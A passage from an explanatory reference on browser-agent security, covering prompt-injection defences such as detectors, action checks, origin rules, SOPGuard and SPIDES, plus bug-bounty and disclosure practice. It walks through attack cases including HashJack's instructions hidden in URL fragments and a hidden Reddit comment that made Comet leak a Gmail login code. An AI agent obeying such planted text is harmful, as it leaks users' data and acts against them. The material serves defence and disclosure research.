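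Gemini in Chrome also relies on spotlighting, according to Parker. This technique marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Google (2026) compares two ways to do this in its guidance for agent developers. Putting the text between special markers adds little overhead, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can make the rest of the text look trusted. Base64 encoding, which rewrites the text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, prevents this but makes the text about a third longer. Both methods still depend on the model not treating marked text as instructions.

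### Scanning what the model reads

Anthropic runs probes on the results of Claude's tool calls, such as the text of an opened email, to look for planted instructions. In machine learning, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads a larger model's internal activity, so it takes little compute to run. When a probe detects a likely attack, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, to check with the user. This leaves the decision to the model the attacker is trying to deceive. Chrome instead blocks actions based on content that its detector has classified as an attack. The detector runs while Gemini plans the next step.

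Detectors can miss attacks or raise alarms over harmless pages. Wang and colleagues tested five published detectors on five types of site, with 100 hostile and 100 clean pages for each type. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the hostile pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of the clean ones, depending on the type of site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the hostile pages and still flagged up to 39% of the clean ones. None of the five had low rates of both errors. The test didn't include the detectors that Anthropic and Google use in their products.

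Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, trained two small guard models solely to detect planted instructions. For training data, they had GPT-5 write web pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles, then planted instructions in copies of them. At each step, the guard receives the user's request, a screenshot and the page's text. It writes out its reasoning and decides whether to flag the page while the agent chooses its next action. If the guard flags the page, the user decides whether the task continues. The guard took two to three seconds per step and the agents took five to eight, so it added no delay.

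The larger guard caught 98.4% of attacks, with no false alarms, on pages made in the same way as its training data. It caught between 88% and 94% on three sets of attacks from other sources. Chen, Cao and colleagues then added the guard to working agents. On an Amazon shopping task, it cut the attack success rate from 96.5% to zero for an agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro, and from 31.7% to 1.7% for one running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A warning in the agents' standing instructions helped much less, and the Claude agent's rate rose to 42.2% with it. The guard also slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks, most of all in shopping.

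Both agents used models that were old by 2026, and the attackers didn't adapt to the guard over repeated attempts. The guard did withstand a planted line that told it to report the page as safe. In the failures that Chen, Cao and colleagues examined, the guard detected the planted instruction but lost track of it while reasoning and classified the page as harmless, even though detection was its only task.

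### Checking each action against the request

An action check can stop an attack that the detectors missed. In Claude in Chrome, a classifier that Anthropic added for the general release reviews steps such as opening a new site or typing text. Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, can veto an action and send feedback to the planning model. After repeated vetoes, the planning model can return control to the user.

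When Zenity's newsletter signup led Atlas to send WhatsApp messages, an action check could reasonably have flagged them, however innocent the planted comment looked.

Google gives its critic only a description of the proposed action, never the raw page, so hostile text can't reach the critic directly. But the critic then has less information about why an action might be necessary. Anthropic says its check can use the latest screenshot, which provides more context but may also expose the check to text an attacker has put on the page. The screenshot also raises a privacy concern, because Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check.

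An action check also can't be more precise than the user's request. A request to summarise a page rules out nearly every action, while a request to deal with the inbox could cover replying, forwarding and deleting. An attack may pass the check if it stays within a broad request or supplies false data for a narrow one.

### Limiting the sites

Ordinary code can enforce a list of permitted sites even if an attacker has deceived every model involved. Claude in Chrome blocks some categories of site, such as adult and pirated content, and asks before it opens a financial site. Administrators of company plans can restrict it to sites they approve. Chrome asks the user before its own agent opens certain banking or medical sites, and before the agent signs in with a saved password.

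But a company that puts its mail and file storage on a fixed list of approved sites has already approved the two services that an attacker most wants to combine. A stricter list prevents more attacks, but it also stops the agent from working on any site the administrator didn't think of.

Parker describes a finer-grained design, in which Chrome sets the limits separately for each task. A gating function that is never exposed to web content selects the origins relevant to the task. The agent can only read some of these, but can also click and type on the others. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from any other origin. The model could put stolen data in a web address it makes up, so a fixed rule also limits the addresses it writes to known public ones.

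If a user wants to book a trip using the dates in an email, this design could make the mailbox read-only while letting the agent click and type on the airline's site. A hostile email then couldn't make the agent forward the rest of the user's mail. But Chrome's first version, described in December 2025, tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act, so the agent could apparently send mail from any mailbox it could read.

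### Asking the user

Approval prompts give the user a chance to stop a deceived agent. Claude asks before certain risky steps, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Chrome's agent is supposed to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message, but Parker writes that it "will try to pause", presumably because a model has to recognise these actions first.

People who receive many harmless requests may start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. WebAgentGuard's results give a rough idea of how many false alarms a user might see. In a test with pop-up attacks on popular websites, the larger guard caught 90% of the attacks, and its reported accuracy and precision imply that it flagged about 8% of the harmless pages. If one page in a thousand contained an attack, a user whose agent read a thousand pages would get about 80 false alarms and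 usually one real one. If attacks were rarer, there would be even more false alarms for each real one.

None of the academic tests of defences described here measured how often real people approve a harmful step. The tests of SPIDES, for example, assumed a user who always answers correctly. Trail of Bits, however, considered showing users the exact text an agent is about to read, but expected that people wouldn't review long documents thoroughly and might accept them blindly.

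Anthropic has made automatic approval the default, so users now see fewer approval requests. They may pay more attention to each one, but they depend on a classifier to identify which actions need their approval.

### A same-origin rule for agents

Trail of Bits proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to judge which text is hostile. The software keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, and counts each attached file as a separate origin. The list determines which web requests the agent may make:

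- With no origin on the list, requests can go anywhere.
- With one origin, requests can go only to that origin.
- With several origins, the agent can make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

In the trip example, the agent opens the mailbox, and the mailbox's origin goes on the list. If the email contains planted instructions, the agent can't open the user's file storage or send anything to the attacker's website. But it also can't open the airline's site or search for flights. Trail of Bits would allow searches only while the list is empty, because search results come from many origins and a search can itself leak data. The user would have to copy the dates into a new conversation and name an airline. The agent could then book on that airline's site, but it couldn't compare prices with another airline's.

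The rule also doesn't stop attacks within one site. The hostile email could still make the agent forward other messages to the attacker, since sending mail is a request to the mailbox's own origin. Trail of Bits noted that the agent in their Instagram attack could similarly have leaked data through Instagram's own chat.

SOPGuard, the origin check that Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, is more permissive. It labels each piece of data instead of restricting the whole conversation. Text from a page gets that page's origin as its label, and a summary inherits the labels of everything that went into it. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it asks the user. The agent could therefore use the dates from the email on the airline's site, but SOPGuard would ask the user once before the agent typed them in.

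SOPGuard stopped the leaks in the paper's benchmark and had little effect on ordinary work. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS scored 0.328 on Mind2Web, a test of everyday web tasks, without SOPGuard and 0.324 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Across four benchmarks and three models, SOPGuard made tasks take between 2% and 6% longer.

SOPGuard still depends partly on the model's judgment. When the agent combines material from several pages, the model has to identify which sources contributed to the result. The software could instead label the result with every origin the agent has seen, but that would raise many false alarms. The sources identified by GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 had an average overlap of at least 0.955 with the correct labels, where 1 is a perfect match. Wang and colleagues also planted text to mislead the model about its sources. This increased leaks only slightly and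 took many more attempts, but hostile text can still attack the check itself, a weakness that Trail of Bits' simpler rule doesn't have.

### SPIDES and information-flow control

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and checks them wherever the data goes. Zverev and colleagues at Microsoft and two European research institutes applied it to browser agents in October 2026. They argue that an origin is too large a unit, since a shop's website can contain the shop's own text, strangers' reviews and the customer's saved card.

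SPIDES labels each element of a page. An integrity label records whether the site vouches for the content, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. The user names the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators add the labels. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. The agent's software then enforces the labels as follows:

1. It replaces untrusted or private text with a placeholder. The main model can see that a review exists, but not its contents.
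2. If the task requires processing the hidden text, a second model without any tools can do it. The software puts that model's answer in another placeholder.
3. If the main model needs to read the text, the software reveals it and applies the text's restrictions to the whole conversation from then on.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels of the conversation and of any data the action uses. It asks the user to approve an action that breaks the rules, and it always refuses to run scripts.

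The rules depend on what an action could do. Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site is allowed only if nothing untrusted has influenced the action, because the user may have an account there. An action that can only send data must either meet the same condition or send the data to a destination that is permitted to read it.

In the trip example, the mail site would label the message as untrusted and private. The second model could extract the dates without revealing the message to the main model. The agent would still need the user's approval to type the dates into the airline's form, because untrusted text has influenced the action and the airline isn't a permitted reader of the email. If the main model read the whole message, every later click on the airline's site would need approval too.

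If the labels are correct, planted text can't cause an action in the user's account without the user's approval, whichever model runs the agent. This guarantee doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. An agent that has read nothing untrusted satisfies *T*, so it may still send private data to the wrong place.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked mock websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's actions once planted instructions have reached it, rather than measuring how easily such instructions deceived each model. The table combines their separate results for different types of attack and task.

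| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks, SOPGuard | Attacks, SPIDES | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks, SOPGuard | Tasks, SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% |
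| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.2% |

SOPGuard did much worse here than on its own benchmark because it checks only data that moves between sites, and nearly half of these attacks stayed within a single site. In one of these single-site attacks, a direct message on a mock social network made the agent copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs with SOPGuard and in none with SPIDES.

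SPIDES lowered task success by 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the models. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES, but only as a side effect of hiding passwords and phishing messages, which avoided some refusals by safety filters. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running the models, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

It required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. That may be tolerable for booking a trip, but it would be tedious for dozens of small chores. A user who approves without reading also loses the protection.

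The biggest obstacle is that website operators would have to add the labels and keep them correct. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats unlabelled text as trusted and public. If a shop forgot to label its reviews, a hostile reviewer's instructions would reach the main model as trusted text. SPIDES also works from a text outline of each page, so it would need changes to protect an agent that relies on screenshots, such as Claude in Chrome.

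### Tools offered by websites

Some websites are starting to provide information specifically for agents, though in much less detail than SPIDES requires. The Web Model Context Protocol (WebMCP) lets a site offer an agent ready-made tools, such as a flight search, so the agent doesn't have to find the right boxes and buttons. According to *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products by August 2026.

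These tools give attackers new places to plant instructions. In June, Google warned that a malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters, which the agent may read before it uses the tool. A tool on a legitimate site can also return malicious text from a third party, such as a user's comment.

In a companion guide for websites, Google (2026) recommends hints that mark a tool's output as untrusted, or its action as consequential, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. The hints resemble SPIDES's labels, but each one covers a whole tool instead of a single piece of text. They help only if the agent's software acts on them, and a hostile site can label a harmful tool as read-only. Google's advice to restrict the agent to origins relevant to the task is more robust, because it doesn't depend on the site labelling its tools accurately.

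### Are layered defences enough?

Anthropic wrote that its defences gave it "the confidence" to release Claude in Chrome to all paid plans. The practical case for its approach is strong because training, probes and action checks work on existing websites, need no labels and rarely interrupt the user. Combined layers can also stop many more attacks than one layer alone. If three layers each missed 5% of attacks and failed independently, one attack in 8,000 would get through.

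These layers probably don't fail independently. Anthropic's library of attacks informs the training of both Claude and its safeguards, so an attack unlike anything in the library might get past several layers at once. Zenity's attack on Atlas got past several layers. Zverev and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers repeatedly defeated defences of this sort, and according to Google's guidance, nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself. Those who want enforced limits therefore assume that an attack will eventually deceive the agent, and try to restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

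SPIDES's 0% is a different kind of result from the zeros in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic measured how often a set of attacks succeeded against a protected agent. Zverev and colleagues assumed the attacker already controlled the model and showed that their rules would limit the damage if the labels were right and the user answered correctly. Their approach gives more reason to expect protection against new attacks, but they haven't shown that it works on the open web, where those labels don't exist.

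Riskier tasks justify more inconvenient protection. Layered defences seem adequate for summarising public pages in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts, where a rare failure does little damage. The case for enforced limits is much stronger when an agent can send money, share files or change an account's recovery address. Chrome's design combines both approaches. A model judges which sites a task needs, and the browser restricts the agent to those sites. Google could strengthen this design considerably by enforcing the read-only set of sites, which it left out of the first version.

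## What happens when a researcher reports such a flaw?

A researcher who finds a way to take over a browser agent usually reports it privately to the company that makes the agent. The company then decides whether the finding is a vulnerability, how serious it is and whether to change the product. These decisions vary a good deal. In 2025, Microsoft, Perplexity and Google received the same finding. Microsoft confirmed it as a flaw, Perplexity eventually treated it as critical, and Google classed it as intended behaviour.

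### From private report to publication

Google publishes much of its procedure for Chrome, so it makes a useful example. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* explains most of it. Chromium is the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. A successful report goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher submits a private report with a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the flaw works, and the steps to repeat it.
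2. Google's staff triage the report, which means they try to reproduce the flaw and check whether anyone has reported it before. Only the first report with enough evidence to check can earn a reward.
3. They give the flaw a severity level.
4. Engineers write a repair and release it in an update.
5. The researcher can retest the attack. Zenity Labs twice got past Perplexity's block on local files this way.
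6. A panel decides on the bounty, which Google considers only after the repair.
7. Google issues a CVE when the repair reaches the stable version of Chrome, if the flaw affected that version.
8. Fourteen weeks after the repair enters Chromium's code, Google normally opens the bug record to the public.

Microsoft, Perplexity and Opera also build their browsers on Chromium, so the last delay gives them time to release the same fix. But the fourteen weeks start only once a fix exists, so a company that never fixed the flaw could keep it secret indefinitely.

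Researchers often set a deadline, counted from the day of the report, after which they will publish the flaw. Ninety days is common, and SQ Magazine reports that Google's AI bounty programme uses it. The deadline gives the company time to protect users before attackers learn of the flaw, and a reason not to delay. It works less well if the company has decided not to fix the flaw, because publication then warns users but also gives attackers a method that still works.

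In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them not to disclose anything until it confirms in writing, and it sets no deadline for that confirmation. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, sum up Google's position as "we buy bugs, not silence". Google asks for reasonable notice and pays the reward only if researchers allow time for a repair.

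AI has made triage harder in two ways. First, people use it to generate many poor reports. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* warns that Google has banned accounts for repeatedly sending them. Anthropic may close unvalidated ones as "Not Applicable". According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*, the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared programme, has temporarily stopped taking reports.

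The second is that an attack on a model may not work every time. Brown and Jaycox explain that when Google's staff can't reproduce one, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the behaviour appears once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even so, about one in six of the 140 or so reports in the programme's first year led a product team to make changes, a rate similar to that across Google's bounty programmes.

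### Which attacks the companies accept

OpenAI has the most specific rule on prompt injection. Its safety bug bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, including a browser agent, and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive data. The attack must work at least half the time to qualify.

This threshold makes triage manageable, since an attack that just meets it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. But it is far too high as a measure of danger. An attack that worked one time in ten wouldn't qualify, but an attacker who sent it to ten people would have a 65% chance of hijacking at least one agent, if the attempts were independent.

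Google's Chromium security FAQ treats a page's influence on Gemini's answers in Chrome as expected, even if the user can't see the text responsible. But an indirect injection that causes unintended actions or leaks information may count as a security flaw. The researcher has to supply a recording from a fresh session and all the files used in the demonstration.

Google has a separate bug bounty programme for AI products such as the Gemini apps and Gmail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that prompt injections are out of scope there. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* cites Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, including an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. The exclusion probably covers only injections that change what a model writes.

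Microsoft's Copilot Bounty Program includes Copilot Mode in Edge and pays between $100 and $30,000. It excludes attempts to extract the model's confidential instructions, flaws that require extensive or unlikely actions by the user, and prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. At a live hacking event that has since closed, Microsoft doubled the award for injections that leak a user's data without any action by the user.

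Anthropic's bounty policy doesn't mention prompt injection. It covers vulnerabilities in the company's "infrastructure and code", requires a working proof of concept and excludes issues with "model content and responses", such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (ways to make a model break its maker's rules). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for jailbreaks, but only for general methods of extracting dangerous biological information, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

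Neither programme clearly covers a hostile email that makes Claude share the user's files. The harm comes from an action, so this is more than a content issue, but the cause may be the model rather than the code. Anthropic invites people to email it about safety issues and "similar concerns", but doesn't promise a bounty.

Anthropic's older *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excluded "adversarial testing of our models" and account takeovers. These exclusions may be part of why Anthropic ruled Zenity Labs' second report ineligible. The account takeover exclusion seems aimed at researchers who break into other people's accounts, so it doesn't fit a demonstration on test accounts well.

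Perplexity's rules for handling reports are less clear than its practice. It takes reports through Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne. Bugcrowd rejected the finding because it could not identify a security impact, but Perplexity later treated it as critical.

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they usually affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and there may be infinitely many of them. The last two reasons also apply to indirect prompt injection, which helps explain why companies are wary of it. The first doesn't, because the victim of an indirect injection didn't write the hostile text.

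### Duplicates and legal protection

The rules on duplicates help explain how several reports about Claude were closed while the flaw remained. Anthropic pays only one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. It is working on a broad fix for ways to bypass command approval in its coding tool, Claude Code, and warns that new reports of such bypasses will probably be closed as duplicates. Microsoft similarly excludes types of flaws for which it is already investigating a general solution.

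This is a reasonable way to decide whom to pay, but users can't tell from the label "duplicate" whether the flaw is still there. Dispatch, for example, kept running for months after Anthropic accepted a report about it as valid and closed the report as a duplicate.

Researchers also need a promise, called a safe harbour, that a company won't sue them for testing its product. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but it alone decides what qualifies. Under the policy, researchers must not make threats or demand payment as a condition of disclosure. They also need written confirmation before publishing, and may lose the protection if they publish without it.

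Microsoft's programme has its own safe harbour terms. Google's rules against misusing generative AI exempt scientific and educational work. Brown and Jaycox say this exemption covers security researchers, but it is narrower than a promise not to sue. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty contains no safe harbour. For attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, OpenAI requires researchers to comply with the terms of any other company involved.

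That last condition points to a general problem with testing browser agents. Zenity Labs' attacks on Atlas went through WhatsApp and Amazon, and either company could object regardless of what OpenAI promises. Researchers can reduce the risk by building mock websites, as the academic teams did, but then they haven't shown that the attack works on the real ones.

### HashJack

In HashJack, the attacker hides instructions in the fragment of a link to a legitimate website. A fragment is an optional ending to a web address that tells the browser where on the page to go, and the browser doesn't send it to the website. But the AI assistants in Comet, Edge and Chrome received it as part of the page's full address. They treated it as information about the page, with nothing to separate it from the website's own text, although anyone who writes a link can choose its fragment.

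*HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) describes six uses of the technique tested by the network security company Cato Networks. The victim had to open the link and then ask the assistant a question. Depending on the test, the answer might contain a scammer's phone number, false financial news, a wrong medicine dose or a link to a fake login page. The website was unchanged, and its server logs showed nothing unusual.

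The effects differed between products. Comet could send the user's account details to the attacker in the background, which makes this a takeover flaw in Comet. The assistants in Edge and Chrome only wrote misleading text and links. Edge asked for confirmation before it opened a link, and Chrome often turned links into Google searches.

Cato reported the finding to each company separately:

- **Microsoft** acknowledged the report on 20 August 2025, the day it arrived. It confirmed the issue on 12 September and reported a repair on 27 October. It also looked for similar attacks and addressed those.
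- **Perplexity** received the report on 30 July, but Cato could not reach the company and opened a case with Bugcrowd on 14 August. Bugcrowd closed it five days later as "Not Applicable". It reopened the case on 21 August, after Cato supplied more scenarios, but nothing further happened until 10 October. Perplexity then admitted that it had mishandled the report, and the case received the top priority, for critical flaws. The final repair came on 18 November.
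- **Google** received the report on 23 August, and an engineer reproduced the behaviour within two days. Google accepted only a low-severity bug, which was that Chrome sometimes failed to turn a link into a search. It directed Cato to its programme for abuse of its products, which closed a second report on 3 October as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

Cato published on 25 November, 94 days after its report to Google. The behaviour in Chrome was still unresolved.

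Cato also tried the same prompts on Atlas and Claude in Chrome, and they failed. According to Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*, Simonovich said that Claude had no direct access to the fragment. Claude therefore never received the instructions, so we can infer little from its result about how well the model recognises an attack.

The difference in harm explains why Comet's case became critical and Chrome's did not. Edge's assistant did no more than Chrome's, so Google and Microsoft may have disagreed because their rules differ. Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker, but HashJack affects someone else. Google doesn't count control of the assistant's answers as a vulnerability. According to Simonovich, it called HashJack social engineering, meaning that the attack deceives a person without breaking a security boundary. Chromium's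 security FAQ now treats influence from a web address, including the fragment, as expected unless the researcher can show further harm.

Google's position is consistent, and HashJack in Chrome was not a takeover under this reference's definition, but that is a weak reason to leave the behaviour unchanged. Any web page can display false text, but HashJack can make a scammer's false advice appear in the browser's own assistant while the user is on their bank's real website. Claude's immunity also suggests that a company can remove the problem without solving prompt injection, by keeping the URL fragment from the model. Fixing it was not very urgent, though, and Simonovich himself thought widespread exploitation unlikely because the attack takes several steps and needs the user to ask the assistant something.

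### What bounties and CVEs reveal

Reports of BragJack, an attack in which a malicious extension takes over the page that controls the agent, also had very different outcomes. The Hacker News lists bounties totaling $20,500: $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet, $5,000 for Edge, $900 for Opera Neon and $600 for Claude in Chrome.

The size of a bounty is a poor guide to a flaw's severity. The attack had the same effect in Edge as in Claude in Chrome, but Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic. The amounts depend on each company's price list and budget, and on the quality of the report.

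Only the Chrome and Edge flaws received CVEs, with severity scores of 8.8 and 4.2. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, set the Chrome score.

Only organisations authorised by the CVE Program, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign CVE numbers, each within a defined area. Google and Microsoft are authorities for their own products, so they could issue CVE numbers along with their fixes. A vendor that is an authority normally decides first whether to assign a number. If the vendor declines or isn't an authority, the researcher can ask another authority or, as a last resort, MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme.

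A flaw without a CVE may therefore still be real and serious, but it is harder for organisations to track. Security teams use software that checks the programs on their computers against CVE databases, and a flaw without a number may never show up. The number also helps people recognise when different reports describe the same flaw. Forever Security calls the Chrome flaw GlicJack and Unit 42 described it separately, but anyone can look up CVE-2026-0628 and see that they mean the same one.

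ClaudeBleed has no shared vulnerability record, so administrators have no common place to check which versions are affected, and public accounts disagree on whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw. This matters less for home users, whose extensions normally update automatically, but an update protects them only if it includes the fix.

### Do companies repair code and excuse the model?

The table compares the main cases. "First reply" is the time from the report to the first dated response in the published accounts, so a company may have replied earlier. A dash means the accounts don't include this information.

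| Case | Route | First reply | Verdict | Repair | CVE | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HashJack, Edge | Content | Same day | Confirmed | October 2025 | – | November 2025 |
| HashJack, Comet | Content | 20 days, from Bugcrowd | Not applicable, later critical | November 2025 | – | November 2025 |
| HashJack, Gemini in Chrome | Content | 2 days | Intended behaviour | None by publication | – | November 2025 |
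| PleaseFix, Comet | Content | – | – | Before publication | – | March 2026 |
| PleaseFix, Claude in Chrome | Content | 31 days | Informative | New safeguards in August 2026, no public retest | – | August 2026 |
| PleaseFix, Atlas | Content | 37 days | Risk acknowledged | None by August 2026, when Atlas closed | – | August 2026 |
| BioShocking, six products | Content | – | Varied | OpenAI fixed it, Anthropic's patch failed | – | June 2026 |
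| GlicJack, Gemini in Chrome | Command channel, loosely | – | Accepted | January 2026 | CVE-2026-0628 | March 2026 |
| ShadowPrompt, Claude in Chrome | Command channel | 1 day | Accepted | January 2026, supplier's part in February | – | March 2026 |
| ClaudeBleed, Claude in Chrome | Command channel | 1 day | Duplicate | Partial, May 2026 | – | After 6 May 2026 |
| Simulated click, Claude in Chrome | Command channel | 1 day | Already tracked | None by 7 July 2026 | None by 14 July | July 2026 |
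| Permission setting, Claude in Chrome | Command channel | 1 day | Informative | None by 7 July 2026 | None by 14 July | July 2026 |
| BragJack, Edge | Command channel | – | Accepted | July 2026 | CVE-2026-55945 | September 2026 |
| BragJack, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome | Command channel | – | Bounties paid | – | None | September 2026 |
| ThisBash, Claude Dispatch | Command channel | 5 days | Valid, but a duplicate | Shutdown from December 2026 | – | November 2026 |

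In several cases, companies patched flaws in code but classed failures of the model's judgment as informative or intended. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic repaired GlicJack, the Edge flaw and ShadowPrompt, respectively, all of which came from a missing check in ordinary software. Google declined to treat HashJack as a vulnerability, and Anthropic closed Zenity Labs' first report as informative.

But this pattern has too many exceptions to be a rule. Microsoft and Perplexity fixed HashJack, and OpenAI fixed BioShocking, which exploited the model's understanding of a game. Anthropic classed Manifold's finding about the permission setting as informative, although it concerned ordinary code. Zenity Labs' report, also classed as informative, included a missing approval check. The pattern is clearer for CVEs, since both known ones are for flaws in browser code, but two cases are weak evidence.

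The verdicts seem to depend more on whether the attack crossed a boundary that the company had already committed to defending. Google doesn't want extensions to control a privileged panel, so GlicJack was plainly a flaw, but Google has never guaranteed that strangers can't influence Gemini's answers. Anthropic considered the permission setting internal and saw no vulnerability until someone showed that an outsider could reach it.

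Published cases also probably make companies look less willing to fix flaws than they are, because researchers have more reason to write about a disputed report than about one that led to a quiet fix. A first verdict can also change. Perplexity's case went from "Not Applicable" to critical after Cato sent more scenarios, though the underlying flaw was the same. A researcher who can show an agent sending private data to a stranger therefore has a much better chance of having the report accepted than one who shows only a strange answer.

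## Why is disclosure harder when the flawed product is the AI company's own agent?

Every software company has some conflict of interest when it judges reports about its own products. With a browser agent, the same company often also trains the model, tests how well it resists attacks and publishes the results. Much of the agent runs on the company's servers, where outsiders can't inspect it.

### One company, several roles

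Anthropic has all these roles for Claude in Chrome. Accepting a report that the model obeys hostile emails would be awkward given a published attack success rate close to zero. Anthropic also decides whether a failure is in the code, which its bounty covers, or in the model's responses, which it doesn't. When different companies make the parts, each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, as 1Password did when it traced the theft of its users' passwords to Perplexity's browser.

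There is no public evidence that a company rejected a report to protect its safety figures, and Anthropic has published figures that are worse than its earlier ones. When it retested one older model in August 2026, the rate rose from 1.4% to 16.7%. AI companies also look for attacks themselves. OpenAI wrote that its automated red-teaming had found a new class of prompt injection against Atlas, and that it had responded with a retrained model and stronger safeguards. Outsiders learn about attacks found this way only if the company chooses to describe them.

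A company can also pay outsiders to look for flaws. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned before it launched the Comet browser. The testers found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail. Paid auditors usually get more access and cooperation than uninvited researchers, but the public has to wait for the results. Trail of Bits published these in February 2026, at least half a year after people started using Comet.

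### Duplicates that outsiders can't check

When a company closes a report as a duplicate, the researcher has to trust the company's description of another report. Anthropic told LayerX that ClaudeBleed duplicated "a prior report tracking the same issue". LayerX can't tell from that description when the earlier report arrived or how much of the flaw it covered.

Anthropic has good reasons not to show the earlier report. It may belong to another researcher, and sharing it with each new reporter would spread the details of an open flaw. But Anthropic could still share the date, the status and a one-line description of the flaw.

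Anthropic already uses a stronger method for bugs that its models find in other people's software. It keeps a public ledger with a hash of each finding, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text (Anthropic, 2026). The hash reveals practically nothing about the text, but changing a single letter of the text produces a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can check that the details match the hash.

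Anthropic could publish a hash of each report in the same way and, once the flaw is fixed, show the original to researchers who report later. They could then confirm that it existed before their own. Someone would still have to read both reports to judge whether they describe the same flaw.

A public record also lets outsiders find and correct mistakes, which they can't do with a private list of duplicates. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, compared an earlier version of the ledger with public advisories. It found that the ledger listed CVE numbers for only 14 findings and left out others that existed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic counted 230 CVE records.

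### Checking a repair from outside

Anyone can download an extension, unpack it and compare its code with an earlier version, as Manifold did in July. Outsiders can't do this with a model or classifier that runs on the company's servers, and the company can change it without a new version number appearing on the user's computer. Repeating the attack once doesn't settle the question either, because it may fail by chance rather than because of a fix.

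Suppose an attack works in one attempt out of five. After the company announces a fix, the researcher tries the attack ten times and fails every time. Even if the fix changed nothing, this would happen about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the attack worked only one time in twenty, the researcher would need 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%.

Partial improvements are harder to confirm. A researcher would need roughly 430 attempts on each version to tell a 10% success rate from a 5% one, assuming independent attempts, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researcher can't run more attempts on the old version after the company has replaced it.

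Even if the reported attack fails hundreds of times, attacks with different wording may still work, because the company may have trained the model on the reported text. The BioShocking results are also hard to judge, because Mascellino reports LayerX's conclusions that OpenAI's fix worked and Anthropic's failed, but not how many attempts each conclusion was based on.

A repair on the server can reach every user at once, which is a big advantage. By contrast, after Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt in the extension, people with older versions remained exposed for weeks. A company could keep making repairs on the server and still make them easier to check. It could let the researcher test the old and new systems side by side, or publish the reported attack's success rate before and after the change, with the number of attempts.

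### Brave's report on Comet

Brave's 2025 report on Comet shows how an incomplete fix can look complete. Brave makes a competing browser and was building its own agent at the time. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that they examined Comet and another product to compare them with Brave's agent.

When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, the browser gave the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request. In Brave's demonstration, a hidden comment on Reddit made Comet read a login code from the user's Gmail and reveal it to the attacker, who could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

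| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives one week's notice that it will publish |
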